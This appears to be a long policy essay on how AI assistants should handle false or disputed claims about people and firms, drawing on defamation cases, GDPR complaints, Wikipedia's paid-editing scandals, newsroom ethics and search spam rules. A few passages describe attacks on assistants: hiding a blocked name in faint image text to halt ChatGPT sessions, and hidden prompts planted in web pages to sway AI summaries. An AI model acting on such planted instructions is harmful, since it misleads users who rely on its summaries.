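In Delaware, a plaintiff suing for defamation has to show that a statement would damage a reputation, that it was about the plaintiff, that someone else received it and would have understood it as damaging, and that it caused injury. Public figures must also prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They don't have to prove spite. Private plaintiffs usually have less to prove. In Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, negligence in checking the facts can be enough.

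These rules suit newspapers, where a reporter and an editor decide what to print and every reader gets the same words. An assistant writes each answer for one user, may write something different for the next, and has no editor to read the answer first.

This makes it hard to prove that anyone else received the statement, and often the plaintiff typed the question. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that Google told the court Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named "a single person who was actually misled". Starbuck points to two unnamed people who asked him about the accusations, and to output from Google's own chatbot, according to which it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted that the figure could be right. But chatbots don't normally have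 access to other people's conversations, so the figure is probably fabricated too. Google's records would be much better evidence, and discovery may produce them.

Malice is even harder to prove, because a public figure must show what the people responsible for the statement knew, and nobody at Google wrote it. Starbuck's lawyers rely mainly on his earlier complaints. He had posted about false statements in 2023 and 2024, and exchanged emails with a Google employee, who eventually told him that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department then received two letters from him in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Neither side has shown Adams the letters. They could be strong evidence if they listed particular falsehoods that Google's tools went on repeating, but if they complained about other falsehoods, Google can argue that it could not have foreseen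 a new story about a shooting.

A complaint has legal value even if nobody answers it, because it makes it harder for the developer to claim ignorance. This helps people with a genuine grievance, but it also gives a cautious developer a reason to remove anything a lawyer objects to, since checking whether the statement is true takes time.

Developers also rely on their warnings that answers may be wrong. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the evidence showed that the person who read the false statement had seen such warnings. The plaintiff also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. Adams declined to follow that decision before discovery because she had no evidence of which warnings Google's users saw. A general warning would not have helped Wolf River's customers much, because it applies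 equally to every sentence and they could not have used it to work out which one to doubt.

Wolf River's case fits the doctrine better than Starbuck's. Customers saw the claim and canceled contracts, and Wolf River may not have to prove malice if the court treats it as a private party. American developers also probably can't rely on Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people post, because the assistant generates the text itself. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the law professors Volokh and Bambauer, discusses why Section 230 doesn't protect them. Even so, by late 2025 no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*.

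According to ASIS International (2026), Google's AI Overviews falsely linked two Munich publishers to fraudulent schemes, and Google left the claims up after the publishers sent a formal demand to stop. A German court held Google liable. TechHelp reports that Google calls the errors narrow and specific and plans to appeal.

### Correction under data protection law

Individuals can complain under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, without proving malice or lost business. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate. The rule covers only data about people, so Pellworth could not use it to dispute claims about its boilers, but its chief executive could use it to challenge a false story about a bribe.

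The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two such complaints about ChatGPT. The first, in April 2024, was about a wrong date of birth for noyb's founder. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). The second, in March 2025, was about a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children. The answer gave the correct number and sex of his children and the right home town, which made the false claim easier to believe.

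OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved by adding web search. noyb agrees that ChatGPT no longer tells the story, but objects that the false data may remain in the model. If they do, the model could repeat the accusation when it answers without searching. The Irish Data Protection Commission now leads the case, which noyb still listed as pending in November 2026.

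Regulators have settled little so far. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly for breaching the accuracy rule (Chiara, 2025). According to PPC Land, the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because the case should have passed to Ireland, so the annulment doesn't settle whether ChatGPT was accurate enough. In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a Dutch complaint that took 19 months. The complainant wanted a copy of any personal data in OpenAI's training material. OpenAI explained it has no index of the material by person. It searched for the complainant's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training. The complainant objected to OpenAI's answers but later stopped replying, at which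 point the regulator closed the case as amicably resolved.

The most detailed account of how OpenAI handles corrections comes from four Canadian regulators, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) and the accompanying full report. OpenAI first verifies that the information belongs to the person asking, usually through an email address or telephone number. It then checks whether ChatGPT produces the disputed statement and considers factors such as whether the person is a public figure. If the statement is false, OpenAI may retrain the model slightly to correct it. If that fails, it adds the person's name or other verified details to a blocklist, which stops ChatGPT from answering questions that contain them.

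The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that blocking may sometimes be the only option, because a model has no database of facts to edit. But the regulators found that the process failed people OpenAI could not verify, such as those with common names. OpenAI has since added two better methods. It can make ChatGPT search the web whenever a user asks about someone who has requested a correction, and it can block a single detail about a public figure without blocking the rest. The federal office considers the complaint conditionally resolved, though it relied largely on OpenAI's description of these measures.

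Search seems to reduce invented claims. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 model, the rate of invented claims in short biographies was 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. Those biographies were of notable people, about whom there is plenty to find. Search would have helped Holmen less if the only thing written about him had been a neighbor's blog post telling the murder story.

### Names ChatGPT would not write

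In November 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever the name David Mayer came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Hood's name was probably the first that OpenAI blocked. ChatGPT had claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct. He gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the error or face a lawsuit, and in April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, a law professor, had written about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented about him, but he says he never sued and never heard from OpenAI. ChatGPT could still discuss Mark Walters, who did sue. OpenAI explained only the block on Mayer's name,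 which it removed and blamed on a tool's mistake. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* argues that the company blocked names to avoid nuisance legal threats. That explanation fits Hood's case, but nobody outside OpenAI can say why the company blocked the others.

Blocking Hood's name stopped the false story, but it also stopped ChatGPT from telling anyone that he was a whistleblower. Blocking a name harms other people who share it, and would hinder a teacher who wants help with a class list that includes a David Mayer. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that a stranger could end someone else's session by hiding the name in faint letters in an image. An organization could have exploited the same weakness. For example, Pellworth could have put a blocked name in small print at the bottom of a recall notice it had to publish, and ChatGPT might have been unable to summarize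 the page.

### Complaints from officials

On July 9, 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots had ranked the last five presidents on antisemitism. According to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Donald Trump last, despite his decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem and his part in the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. Bailey called the answers deeply misleading, cited Missouri's consumer protection law, and demanded internal records on how the companies select and suppress information.

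A ranking of presidents is a judgment, and a state should not decide which ranking a chatbot may give. Two constitutional scholars made much the same point in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. One of them, Genevieve Lakier, explained that officials may enforce consumer law but may not threaten to use it to change how a company's product ranks the president. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* against a New York regulator who had put similar pressure on insurers. Kazaryan and Haek point out that Bailey himself had helped lead a lawsuit that accused the Biden administration of bullying social media companies.

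No lawsuit against the four companies appears to have followed, and Bailey has since left office. Letters like these can influence companies even without a lawsuit. Evelyn Douek, the other scholar, warned that companies may prefer to appease officials even when the law is on their side, and that a demand for documents can turn up embarrassing emails. If a company did adjust its model in response, there would be no court ruling and probably no public announcement.

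Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had a much better complaint. Someone had asked Gemma, a Google model that developers can download, whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* reports that Gemma answered yes and listed news articles as evidence. Blackburn wrote in a letter quoted by Android Authority that the links led to error pages and unrelated stories, and that no such accusation existed. She published the letter on October 31, 2025, and within hours Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*). Google said it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers.

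The removal did not correct the model itself. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) summarizes a second letter, in which the senator noted that developers could still use the copies they had downloaded. She also pointed out that Gemini did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. This is good evidence that Google can build a more reliable product, but not that it could make every small downloadable model equally reliable. Testing her broader charge of bias against conservatives would require asking Gemma the same question about Democrats. She ended by demanding that Google shut its models down until it could control them, which would also have deprived users of the models' correct answers.

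The federal government can also apply pressure as a customer. Trump's July 2025 executive order bars federal agencies from buying AI "infused with partisan bias or ideological agendas such as critical race theory", KION reports, and calls for models that put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first. A buyer can reasonably insist on accuracy, but experts warned at the time that ideology is much harder to test for, so a developer has to guess what officials will object to. If it sells the same model to everyone, its guess will also affect the answers the public gets. Meta's settlement with Starbuck, in which it promised to work on political bias, came a month after the order, though the timing alone doesn't show that the order led to the settlement.

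### What a fair correction channel needs

A developer that considers only its own costs will check the complaints most likely to lead to lawsuits, even if others have more merit. Suppose checking a complaint costs $100 and defending a lawsuit costs $500,000. If a letter from Pellworth's lawyers carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a suit, ignoring it has an expected cost of $500, so the developer checks it. A complaint from a plumber with no lawyer might carry a 1-in-100,000 chance, so ignoring it has an expected cost of $5, which is less than the cost of checking.

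A fair channel therefore has to apply the same standard of evidence to everyone. Blackburn got a response within hours, while Wolf River's executives got nothing from Google's tools, even though their evidence was nearly the same. In both cases the cited pages did not support the accusation. Both complaints would have succeeded under a rule requiring developers to remove any damaging factual claim about a named party if the assistant's sources don't support it, whoever complains. Where the answer cites nothing, as in Holmen's case, the developer should look for a source and remove the claim if it can't find one. It can restore the claim if someone later produces a court record. Because the developer does the checking, the complainant doesn't need a lawyer. Pellworth also couldn't use the rule to remove a report of a genuine recall, however many lawyers it has.

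The channel should correct factual errors without changing the tone. A developer could check Bailey's complaint that the answers had left out the embassy move and the Abraham Accords. If they had, it might be right to add them, whether or not that changed the ranking. A demand to rank Trump higher gives the developer no fact to check. Meta's settlement with Starbuck also went beyond correcting facts. He had complained about specific falsehoods, which Meta could have corrected, but the settlement gave him a role in how its AI handles politics in general. Few people would think that a chatbot inventing a recall justified making Pellworth Meta's adviser on boiler recommendations.

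Newspapers print their corrections and Wikipedia keeps edit requests on public pages, but users discovered ChatGPT's blocked names only by accident. A public record would show the disputed claim, the evidence, the decision and its date. Anyone could then see whether large advertisers win more often than small firms with similar evidence, and a company that had yielded to a letter like Bailey's would have to admit it. Publishing a correction repeats the accusation, which would be cruel to someone like Holmen. The record could instead leave out the person's name, as the Irish regulator did when it described the Dutch complaint in detail. Private individuals should have that protection by default, but companies and elected officials who ask for changes to what the public reads about them have a much weaker claim to it.

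Refusing to say anything about a person should not count as correcting a false claim about them. OpenAI's newer method of blocking a single detail would have let ChatGPT leave out Hood's invented prison sentence and still describe his whistleblowing. A targeted block can also hide a true but unwelcome detail, and people are less likely to notice it than an error message, so developers should disclose these blocks publicly. It is still sensible to withhold some claims during a review. An accusation of child abuse can do great harm in a week, so the developer should suspend that claim as soon as it receives a plausible complaint, and set a deadline for deciding.

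A channel that met all these requirements could still make answers too favorable if only the organizations used it. Suppose an assistant's answers about Pellworth contain ten false statements, five damaging and five flattering. If Pellworth reports only the damaging ones, and the developer checks them honestly and fixes all five, every remaining error flatters Pellworth. Customers, reporters and rivals need access to the same channel so they can report flattering errors and omissions, such as an unmentioned recall.

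## How encyclopedias and newsrooms handle subjects who want better coverage

Wikipedia's volunteers and professional journalists have been answering complaints from the organizations they write about for much longer than AI developers have, and both groups have written rules that developers can borrow from. How well those rules work also matters to developers, because assistants learn from encyclopedias and newspapers and retrieve them as evidence. If Pellworth gets a recall removed from its Wikipedia article, an assistant that reads the article may leave the recall out too.

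### How Wikipedia's rules fit together

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers settle disagreements by discussion, guided by policies they keep amending. Under the spring 2024 version of its verifiability policy, a statement may appear only if a reliable source has published it, even if every editor is sure it is true. Whoever adds or restores a disputed statement has to cite a source that directly supports it. Once someone has done so in good faith, anyone who wants the statement removed has to explain what is wrong with it, for example that the source is unreliable. So a Pellworth employee can't get a well-sourced paragraph removed just by calling it unfair.

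Pellworth's website and press releases count as *self-published*, because nobody independent reviewed them. Editors may cite them for facts about Pellworth itself, provided the material isn't unduly self-serving or exceptional, makes no claims about third parties or unrelated events, is clearly authentic, and doesn't supply most of the article. Editors could cite them for the year Pellworth opened its factory, but not for the claim that it makes "the country's most reliable boiler" or for a remark about leaks in a rival's boilers. *Avoid self-descriptions*, a Wikipedia essay that isn't policy, argues that a subject's description of itself deserves only as much weight as independent sources give it, which may be none.

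A well-sourced statement can still get too much or too little space. Wikipedia handles this through due weight, which gives material space in proportion to its coverage in reliable sources. Due weight is part of the neutral point of view policy, which volunteers cannot agree to set aside. A neutral article therefore need not stand halfway between Pellworth and its critics. If reliable publications have run 40 substantial articles about Pellworth, 6 of them about a recall, then about 150 words on the recall would be proportionate in a 1,000-word Wikipedia article. Editors don't calculate this in practice, and a dangerous fault may deserve more than its share, but 600 words would clearly be too many and half a sentence too few. Placement, headings and pictures also affect weight, so hiding the recall at the bottom of the article could break the rule too.

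Editors should state undisputed facts plainly and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. If nobody disputes a regulator's finding, writing that the regulator "claims" there is a fault favors Pellworth.

Wikipedia gives living people faster protection than it gives companies. Under its biographies of living persons policy, editors must immediately remove contentious material about a living person if it has no good source, whether it is flattering or damaging. But a relevant, well-documented allegation against a public figure belongs in the article, along with any denial, even if the person hates it. The policy also warns against removing appropriate material simply because the subject objects. It doesn't normally cover companies, though a harmful statement about a very small firm may count as a statement about its owner.

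Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline strongly discourages people with a stake in an article from editing it and asks them to propose changes on the article's talk page, where editors discuss it publicly. The terms of use set by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, also require anyone who edits for pay to disclose their employer, client and any other relevant affiliation. Someone writing on behalf of Pellworth's competitor has a conflict of interest, just as Pellworth does.

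Each rule covers cases the others miss. If editors required only verifiability, Pellworth could bury the recall under thirty well-sourced sentences about its awards. The due weight rule prevents this, but it depends on published coverage, which a firm could inflate by planting thirty articles about itself, so editors also need rules about which sources count. Disclosure helps volunteers see which requests to examine most closely.

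### One request, from talk page to decision

Suppose an encyclopedia article about Pellworth says the company recalled 9,000 boilers after a regulator found in 2024 that a valve in them could leak carbon monoxide. The article cites two national newspapers for this. The next sentence alleges that Pellworth's managers had known for years, and cites an installer's blog. Pellworth hires an agency to get the whole passage removed.

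The agency opens an account, names Pellworth as its client and posts a request on the talk page. Since it wants to remove negative text, it should say so and explain why. It argues that the recall is over and that, according to Pellworth's website, the company has repaired every boiler. It offers 300 words about Pellworth's safety program as a replacement.

Under the guideline, the volunteer who picks up the request should search for independent sources themselves and not rely on the ones the paid editor offers. They should also look for important omissions and for unnecessary detail that might overwhelm something negative. The 300 words on the safety program look very much like that kind of detail.

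The volunteer can judge each part of the request separately. She keeps the regulator's finding because two good sources support it and the end of a recall doesn't undo it. She removes the sentence about the managers because a blog can't support an accusation against living people. Any editor could have removed that sentence before Pellworth asked. Pellworth's website is weak support for the repairs, but the volunteer finds a newspaper report that the regulator closed the case in 2025 and adds a sentence about the closure. She adds nothing about the safety program.

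Volunteers who add text on a paid editor's behalf must credit that editor in the *edit summary*, a short note in the article's public history. The agency can ask other volunteers to review the decision, but arguing endlessly against a consensus can count as disruption. Volunteers may also decline to act on a request. The outcome here is more useful to readers than either the original passage or the agency's version, and Pellworth gained most where its complaint was right.

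A Wikipedia volunteer applied the same tests to praise in a discussion about ZoomInfo, a business-data company. The volunteer moved a table of the company's awards out of the article because most of its entries cited press releases, and asked for independent sources to show that the awards were noteworthy.

### Congress, Wiki-PR and Orangemoody

Organizations have often ignored these rules or found ways around them. In January 2006 The Sun, a newspaper in Lowell, Massachusetts, revealed that Representative Marty Meehan's staff had replaced his Wikipedia article with a biography of their own. Volunteers then searched for edits from congressional internet addresses and found more than a thousand. Most seemed to be in good faith, but Senator Joe Biden's staff, for example, had removed and softened descriptions of alleged plagiarism. Later that year, Representative Gil Gutknecht's office twice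 tried to replace a 128-word passage, mostly about his promise to serve no more than 12 years, with 315 flattering words from his official biography. He was about to break that promise by running again, and voters who read the new version would not have learned about it.

People discovered the edits because Wikipedia showed the IP address of anyone who edited without an account. In 2007 a tool called WikiScanner made it easy to look up edits from the networks of companies and governments. Most of the edits it found were minor or harmless. An IP address shows only that someone used a particular network, and WikiScanner would miss a staff member who edited from home under an invented name.

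Wiki-PR, a Texas consulting firm, sold Wikipedia edits that it said were made by a network of established editors and administrators. In 2013, after a long investigation, volunteers blocked or banned more than 250 accounts. They suspected many of being *sockpuppets*, accounts through which one person pretends to be several. Wiki-PR had also planted articles about its clients on sites that accept posts from anyone, and then cited them on Wikipedia. Because the firm reused the same sites, investigators could find its work more easily. Six of its customers also talked to reporters. In June 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation responded by forbidding undisclosed paid editing in its terms of use.

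The ban probably missed some of the people involved. Wiki-PR's chief executive said the company paid hundreds of other editors, who were real people rather than sockpuppets. The firm also claimed it could manage Wikipedia pages for more than 12,000 clients. With that many clients, each of the 250 accounts would have had to serve about 48, so either the firm exaggerated or the ban missed many accounts. Former employees said another firm run by the same founders kept editing clients' articles after the ban.

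The businesses that dealt with Orangemoody, a ring named after the first account volunteers found, were mainly its victims. Its members looked for articles about businesses that Wikipedia had rejected or deleted, often for being too promotional, and demanded money from the businesses to publish and protect the articles. Some members posed as administrators, and the ring may have helped get some of the articles deleted. In August 2015, after a two-month investigation, Wikipedia's administrators blocked 381 accounts and deleted more than 200 articles.

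The scheme worked partly because business owners didn't understand how Wikipedia makes decisions. They know even less about how an AI developer handles complaints, so someone could easily sell them protection from bad answers. A free, public correction channel would make that harder.

All these discoveries depended on someone being careless or talking. A more patient operation with one account per client, different sources each time and discreet customers would leave much less evidence. The number of blocked accounts therefore counts only the covert editing that volunteers caught, and is of little use for estimating how common it is.

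### Small edits and disclosed requests

A recent case suggests that covert editing can go on for years. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* summarizes the bureau's January 2026 investigation, which found that the London public relations firm Portland Communications had hired middlemen to alter clients' Wikipedia pages without disclosing it. Beneficiaries included Qatar, a factional Libyan government and a billion-dollar philanthropy project. The Guardian's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages* dates edits by the alleged contractor to between 2016 and 2021. The edits reportedly buried references to critical reporting on Qatar before the 2022 World Cup. Portland denies any relationship with the contractor. According to The Jerusalem Post, Qatar had hired Portland in 2013, and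 six Portland employees worked on the account over the following years.

Some of the alleged edits replaced critical news references with more positive ones, a change that checking the citations would not reveal. Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) quotes researcher Alberto Fittarelli, who argues that "small Wikipedia edits punch above their weight" because people hardly notice them.

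The Elephant's *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (2026) reports that Wikipedia reversed the changes to its page on AGRA, a Gates-backed farming program in Africa, after a story by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. By then, many people may have read the slanted version. A page with 200 readers a day, for example, is read about 365,000 times in five years. Developers may also have trained models on the slanted version, and fixing the page doesn't change those models.

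Disclosure doesn't remove the advantage of having money. In March 2019 Ashley Feinberg reported in HuffPost on Ed Sussman, a consultant whom Axios, NBC, Nextdoor and Facebook's public relations firm had paid to request changes to Wikipedia articles. Sussman disclosed his clients and, as far as Feinberg reported, broke no clear rule. Spin attributes his success to arguing with a lawyer's rigor against unpaid volunteers. The Signpost (2019), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, found that in 32 days he became the most active contributor to the talk page about NBC News and wrote 38% of the page's text. These figures measure how much he argued, not how much he changed, but a volunteer with an hour to spare could easily give up arguing with him.

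NBC's case is awkward for both encyclopedias and newsrooms because NBC is itself a news organization. Attkisson (2019), in *NBC hired "Wikipedia Whitewasher" in Matt Lauer case*, cites a book in which the reporter Ronan Farrow alleges that NBC wanted to separate Wikipedia references to its executive Noah Oppenheim, the producer Harvey Weinstein and its former host Matt Lauer after the allegations about Lauer became public. The account is third-hand, but such an edit has a clear appeal because each fact could stay on Wikipedia while readers would be less likely to connect them.

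### Whose sources count

Wikipedia can only be as fair as the sources its volunteers accept. If newspapers ignore a firm, it gets a thin article or none. Gregory Kohs, who sold Wikipedia articles to businesses, complained in 2007 that a minor Pokémon character would get 1,200 words while a large company got perhaps 100. Kohs had a service to sell, but the gap he described is a real drawback of requiring independent sources. The alternative would be to let companies fill the gap themselves, but readers are probably better off with a short article than with an advertisement they mistake for an encyclopedia article.

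Accepted sources may also share a bias. If most major newspapers dislike a politician, an article that follows due weight will reflect their dislike. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who became a prominent critic of it, argues that the idea of false balance lets editors favor some views over others regardless of how many people hold each, which he calls the reverse of neutrality.

But popularity is poor evidence about whether a valve leaks. If half the country trusts Pellworth's valve and careful tests show a fault, the article shouldn't give both views equal weight. Sanger has a better case on questions of value, such as whether a senator's tax plan is fair, because newspapers have no special authority to answer them. Editors can report the plan's effects as facts and attribute opinions about its fairness to the people who hold them.

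Researchers have found that articles with many contributors from opposing political sides are at least as neutral as comparable sources, while articles with few or like-minded contributors tend to reflect those contributors' views. Few people edit the article on a company such as a boiler maker, so company pages may benefit little from a variety of editors, even though organizations have the most reason to interfere with those pages.

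### What assistants can take from Wikipedia

An assistant can apply most of Wikipedia's tests of evidence with little change. It can rely on Pellworth's website for the location of its factory but not for the quality of its boilers, search beyond the sources Pellworth offers, and keep well-documented criticism that Pellworth dislikes.

An AI assistant can also check for disclosures that human readers rarely look for. In 2012 a Munich court ruled that a company's edits to Wikipedia were covert advertising, and noted that nobody can expect readers to search talk pages for disclosures. An assistant could open the talk page in a second or two, and if it found that a paid editor had supplied half the article, it could treat that half as coming from an interested source.

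Unlike Wikipedia, an assistant has no talk page and no community of editors who can see and undo its work. Wikipedia's volunteers uncovered Orangemoody by comparing public articles, but nobody can compare answers that only one user has seen. Wikipedia can also manage with vague terms such as "unduly self-serving" because people argue about how to apply them. An assistant has to decide alone and immediately, and if its training has made it too lenient toward companies, it will repeat the mistake in thousands of conversations.

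### Advertisers and paid content

Many newspapers, unlike Wikipedia, depend on advertising, so a newspaper that reports Pellworth's recall may lose Pellworth as an advertiser. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells journalists in its code of ethics to deny advertisers favored treatment and resist pressure to influence coverage. Newsrooms usually try to do this by separating the staff who sell advertising from those who decide what to publish, so that the person who sells Pellworth a full-page ad has no say over the recall story.

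This separation is hardest to check when a newspaper publishes nothing. Others can criticize a softened story, but an editor who drops one to please an advertiser may leave no trace. TBIJ avoids pressure from advertisers by asking readers for money, and tells them that it doesn't answer to advertisers, shareholders or governments. Donors can have interests too, so a newsroom that depends on them needs a similar separation.

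Readers also need to know which articles someone paid for. *Native advertising* imitates the news or reviews around it. According to Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, the US Federal Trade Commission treats an advertisement as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it comes from an impartial source. The more closely an advertisement resembles the publisher's own articles, the more likely it is to need a label. Britain's advertising regulator applied a similar idea in 2012, when it found that two footballers had agreed on tweets with Nike's marketing team and posted them without clearly identifying them as marketing.

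By that standard, a paid recommendation in an assistant's own words would need the clearest label, because it would look exactly like the rest of the answer. OpenAI's promise to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers follows the same principle as the newsroom rule. But newspaper readers can compare a paper's coverage of its advertisers with other papers' coverage, while each ChatGPT user sees only a private answer.

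### The right of reply

Journalists routinely contact the people they are about to criticize. The BBC's editorial guidelines say that anyone it accuses of wrongdoing should normally get a fair chance to respond before publication, which it calls a *right of reply*. The Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to diligently seek out the subjects of their stories to give them a chance to answer criticism.

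Suppose a reporter has found three families whose Pellworth boilers leaked and who say the company ignored their complaints. The reporter sends Pellworth the dates, the models and the accusation, and gives it a few days to answer. A vague request for comment about "safety concerns" would be unfair, because Pellworth would have nothing specific to check.

Pellworth replies with a service record showing that one family's boiler contained a faulty part from another manufacturer. It also denies receiving complaints from the other two families. The reporter confirms the record and drops that family from the story. The other two families have emails in which Pellworth acknowledged their complaints, so the reporter keeps their accounts and adds a sentence giving Pellworth's denial.

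Pellworth's reply made the story more accurate because the reporter could check part of it. It didn't give Pellworth a veto or an equal share of the space. If Pellworth had sent 600 words about its commitment to safety, the reporter could reasonably have used one sentence. Advance notice gives a company time to send a lawyer's letter or publish its own version first, but a reporter who gave no notice would have risked blaming Pellworth for someone else's faulty part.

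The Guardian's account of the Portland case follows the same practice, reporting both the accusation and Portland's response that it had no relationship with the named contractor and follows guidelines on social media. If the article had said only that Portland "rejects the allegations", readers could not have told whether it was denying the edits, the relationship or both.

### Attribution and corrections

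*Attribution* means saying where a claim comes from, so that readers can judge the source's motives. For example, a reporter might change "Pellworth's boilers use 20% less gas" to "Pellworth says its boilers use 20% less gas". But if independent tests found a saving of 5%, a reporter who gives only Pellworth's figure misleads readers even though the attribution is correct. Attribution works best when the reporter can't settle the question, and it shouldn't replace an easy check.

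Newsrooms also expect to make mistakes and have rules for correcting them. Reuters tells its journalists to always correct errors openly, and the Society of Professional Journalists asks journalists to do so promptly and prominently. Suppose a newspaper prints that Pellworth recalled 90,000 boilers when the number was 9,000. If it quietly changes the number on its website, new readers get the right figure, but a visible correction also helps people who read the old version, including reporters who may have copied it.

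### Access, press releases and false balance

Critics doubt that newsrooms are as independent as their codes require. Reporters need interviews, documents and early information, and an organization can withhold these from anyone who criticizes it. The New York Times' definition of a conflict of interest, which Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy quotes in a note, covers relationships with both news sources and advertisers. A reporter who covers Pellworth every week has more to lose from an angry press office than one who covers it once. Newsrooms can reduce this pressure by relying on court records and regulators' reports, or by giving a damaging story to a reporter who doesn't need Pellworth's cooperation. This works better for a large newspaper than for a trade magazine with two reporters.

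Press releases are an easier way to get into the news. A busy reporter can turn one into an article in twenty minutes, and Pellworth's claims then appear under a newspaper's name. Organizations have more reason to issue them now that press coverage can also influence AI answers. Press releases also contain useful facts, such as the date of a recall, so banning them would be excessive. The important question, even at a good newspaper, is whether the reporter checked anything.

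Routinely seeking a reply can lead to false balance, because a reporter may feel fair after giving each side a paragraph. In 2011 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, adopted a policy on science reporting that warned against this. Programs could include views that opposed the scientific consensus, but had to make clear how credible those views were.

Critics may answer that this gives the reporter too much power to decide which side is credible. That worry is reasonable when the official source also has a stake. Suppose a health ministry inspects a hospital it runs and finds no problems, while nurses report dangerous shortages. A reporter who gives the nurses one sentence because the ministry is the official source would be siding with an interested party. The reporter should look for evidence that neither side controls, such as staffing records or death rates, and give both sides equal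 space only if that evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

### What assistants can take from newsrooms

Assistants can follow the rules on advertisers, attribution and balance, provided their developers keep commercial interests out of the product. Unlike a reporter, an assistant doesn't need interviews with Pellworth, so Pellworth can't punish it by withholding them. It may still be influenced by that pressure through newspapers that need access.

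The right of reply is harder for an assistant to offer because it normally can't phone Pellworth before answering. It can search for Pellworth's published response and report the relevant part, as Wikipedia's editors do. This helps most when Pellworth has answered the specific accusation. A general page about the company's commitment to safety isn't a reply to a report about a leaking valve, even if the assistant can find nothing closer.

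When a newspaper writes that Pellworth did not respond to a request for comment, readers learn that someone asked and that Pellworth chose not to answer. An assistant that finds no response must not use the same phrase, because it hasn't asked Pellworth for comment. It could accurately write "I found no public response from Pellworth", which leaves open the possibility that nobody has asked.

An assistant's answer also has no byline and usually no editor. If an assistant gave a million answers about organizations each day, and an editor needed two minutes to read each one, the developer would need more than 4,000 editors working eight-hour shifts. A developer can have people check a sample, but most users will get answers no person has read.

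Corrections don't reach everyone either. When a developer corrects a false claim about Pellworth, people who ask later get a better answer, but those who asked earlier usually don't hear about the correction. A developer that stores conversations could notify some of them, at least after a serious error, though it would have to search private conversations to find them.

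## How search engines separate optimization from manipulation

A newspaper editor can spend a morning on a complaint from Pellworth, but a search engine has to sort billions of pages, many of them adjusted by their owners to rank higher. Search engines traditionally only ranked other people's pages about Pellworth and didn't write their own.

Google accepts most attempts to influence its search rankings, known as search engine optimization (SEO). It publishes advice on SEO, and its guide to its AI features recommends much the same methods for AI answers, such as first-hand reviews and clear headings. In *An interesting essay on search neutrality*, the Google engineer Matt Cutts credited many optimizers with making their clients' sites "more accessible, relevant, useful, and fast".

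### Purpose, technique and harm

Google's spam policy prohibits techniques that "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems". Sites that use them may rank lower or not appear in the results. Google looks for violations with software and, where needed, human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a *manual action*. Google notifies the site's owner, who can ask it to reconsider.

Everyone who optimizes for search wants a better rank, so wanting one can't count as manipulation. Under most of the search engine rules that affect how organizations come across, a violation depends on the purpose of a practice and on either the technique used or the harm to users.

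Google's rule on *hidden text* mainly concerns techniques, such as white letters on a white background or a font size of zero, but it covers only text that a site hides solely to manipulate search engines. Pellworth may fold its warranty terms into a menu that opens with a click, or add descriptions for blind visitors' screen readers. A white-on-white instruction to recommend Pellworth would break the rule. The prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons probably wouldn't, since they target the user's assistant rather than Google's rankings.

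*Cloaking* means showing search engines one page and people another, with the intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users. Because this definition covers purpose and harm as well as technique, a newspaper may let Google read articles that other visitors must pay for. The rule against cloaking has become harder to apply now that some firms make simplified copies of their pages for AI crawlers. According to PPC Land (2026), Google and Bing indicated in February 2026 that this counts as cloaking. That seems stricter than the written rule, because a faithful copy does not mislead users.

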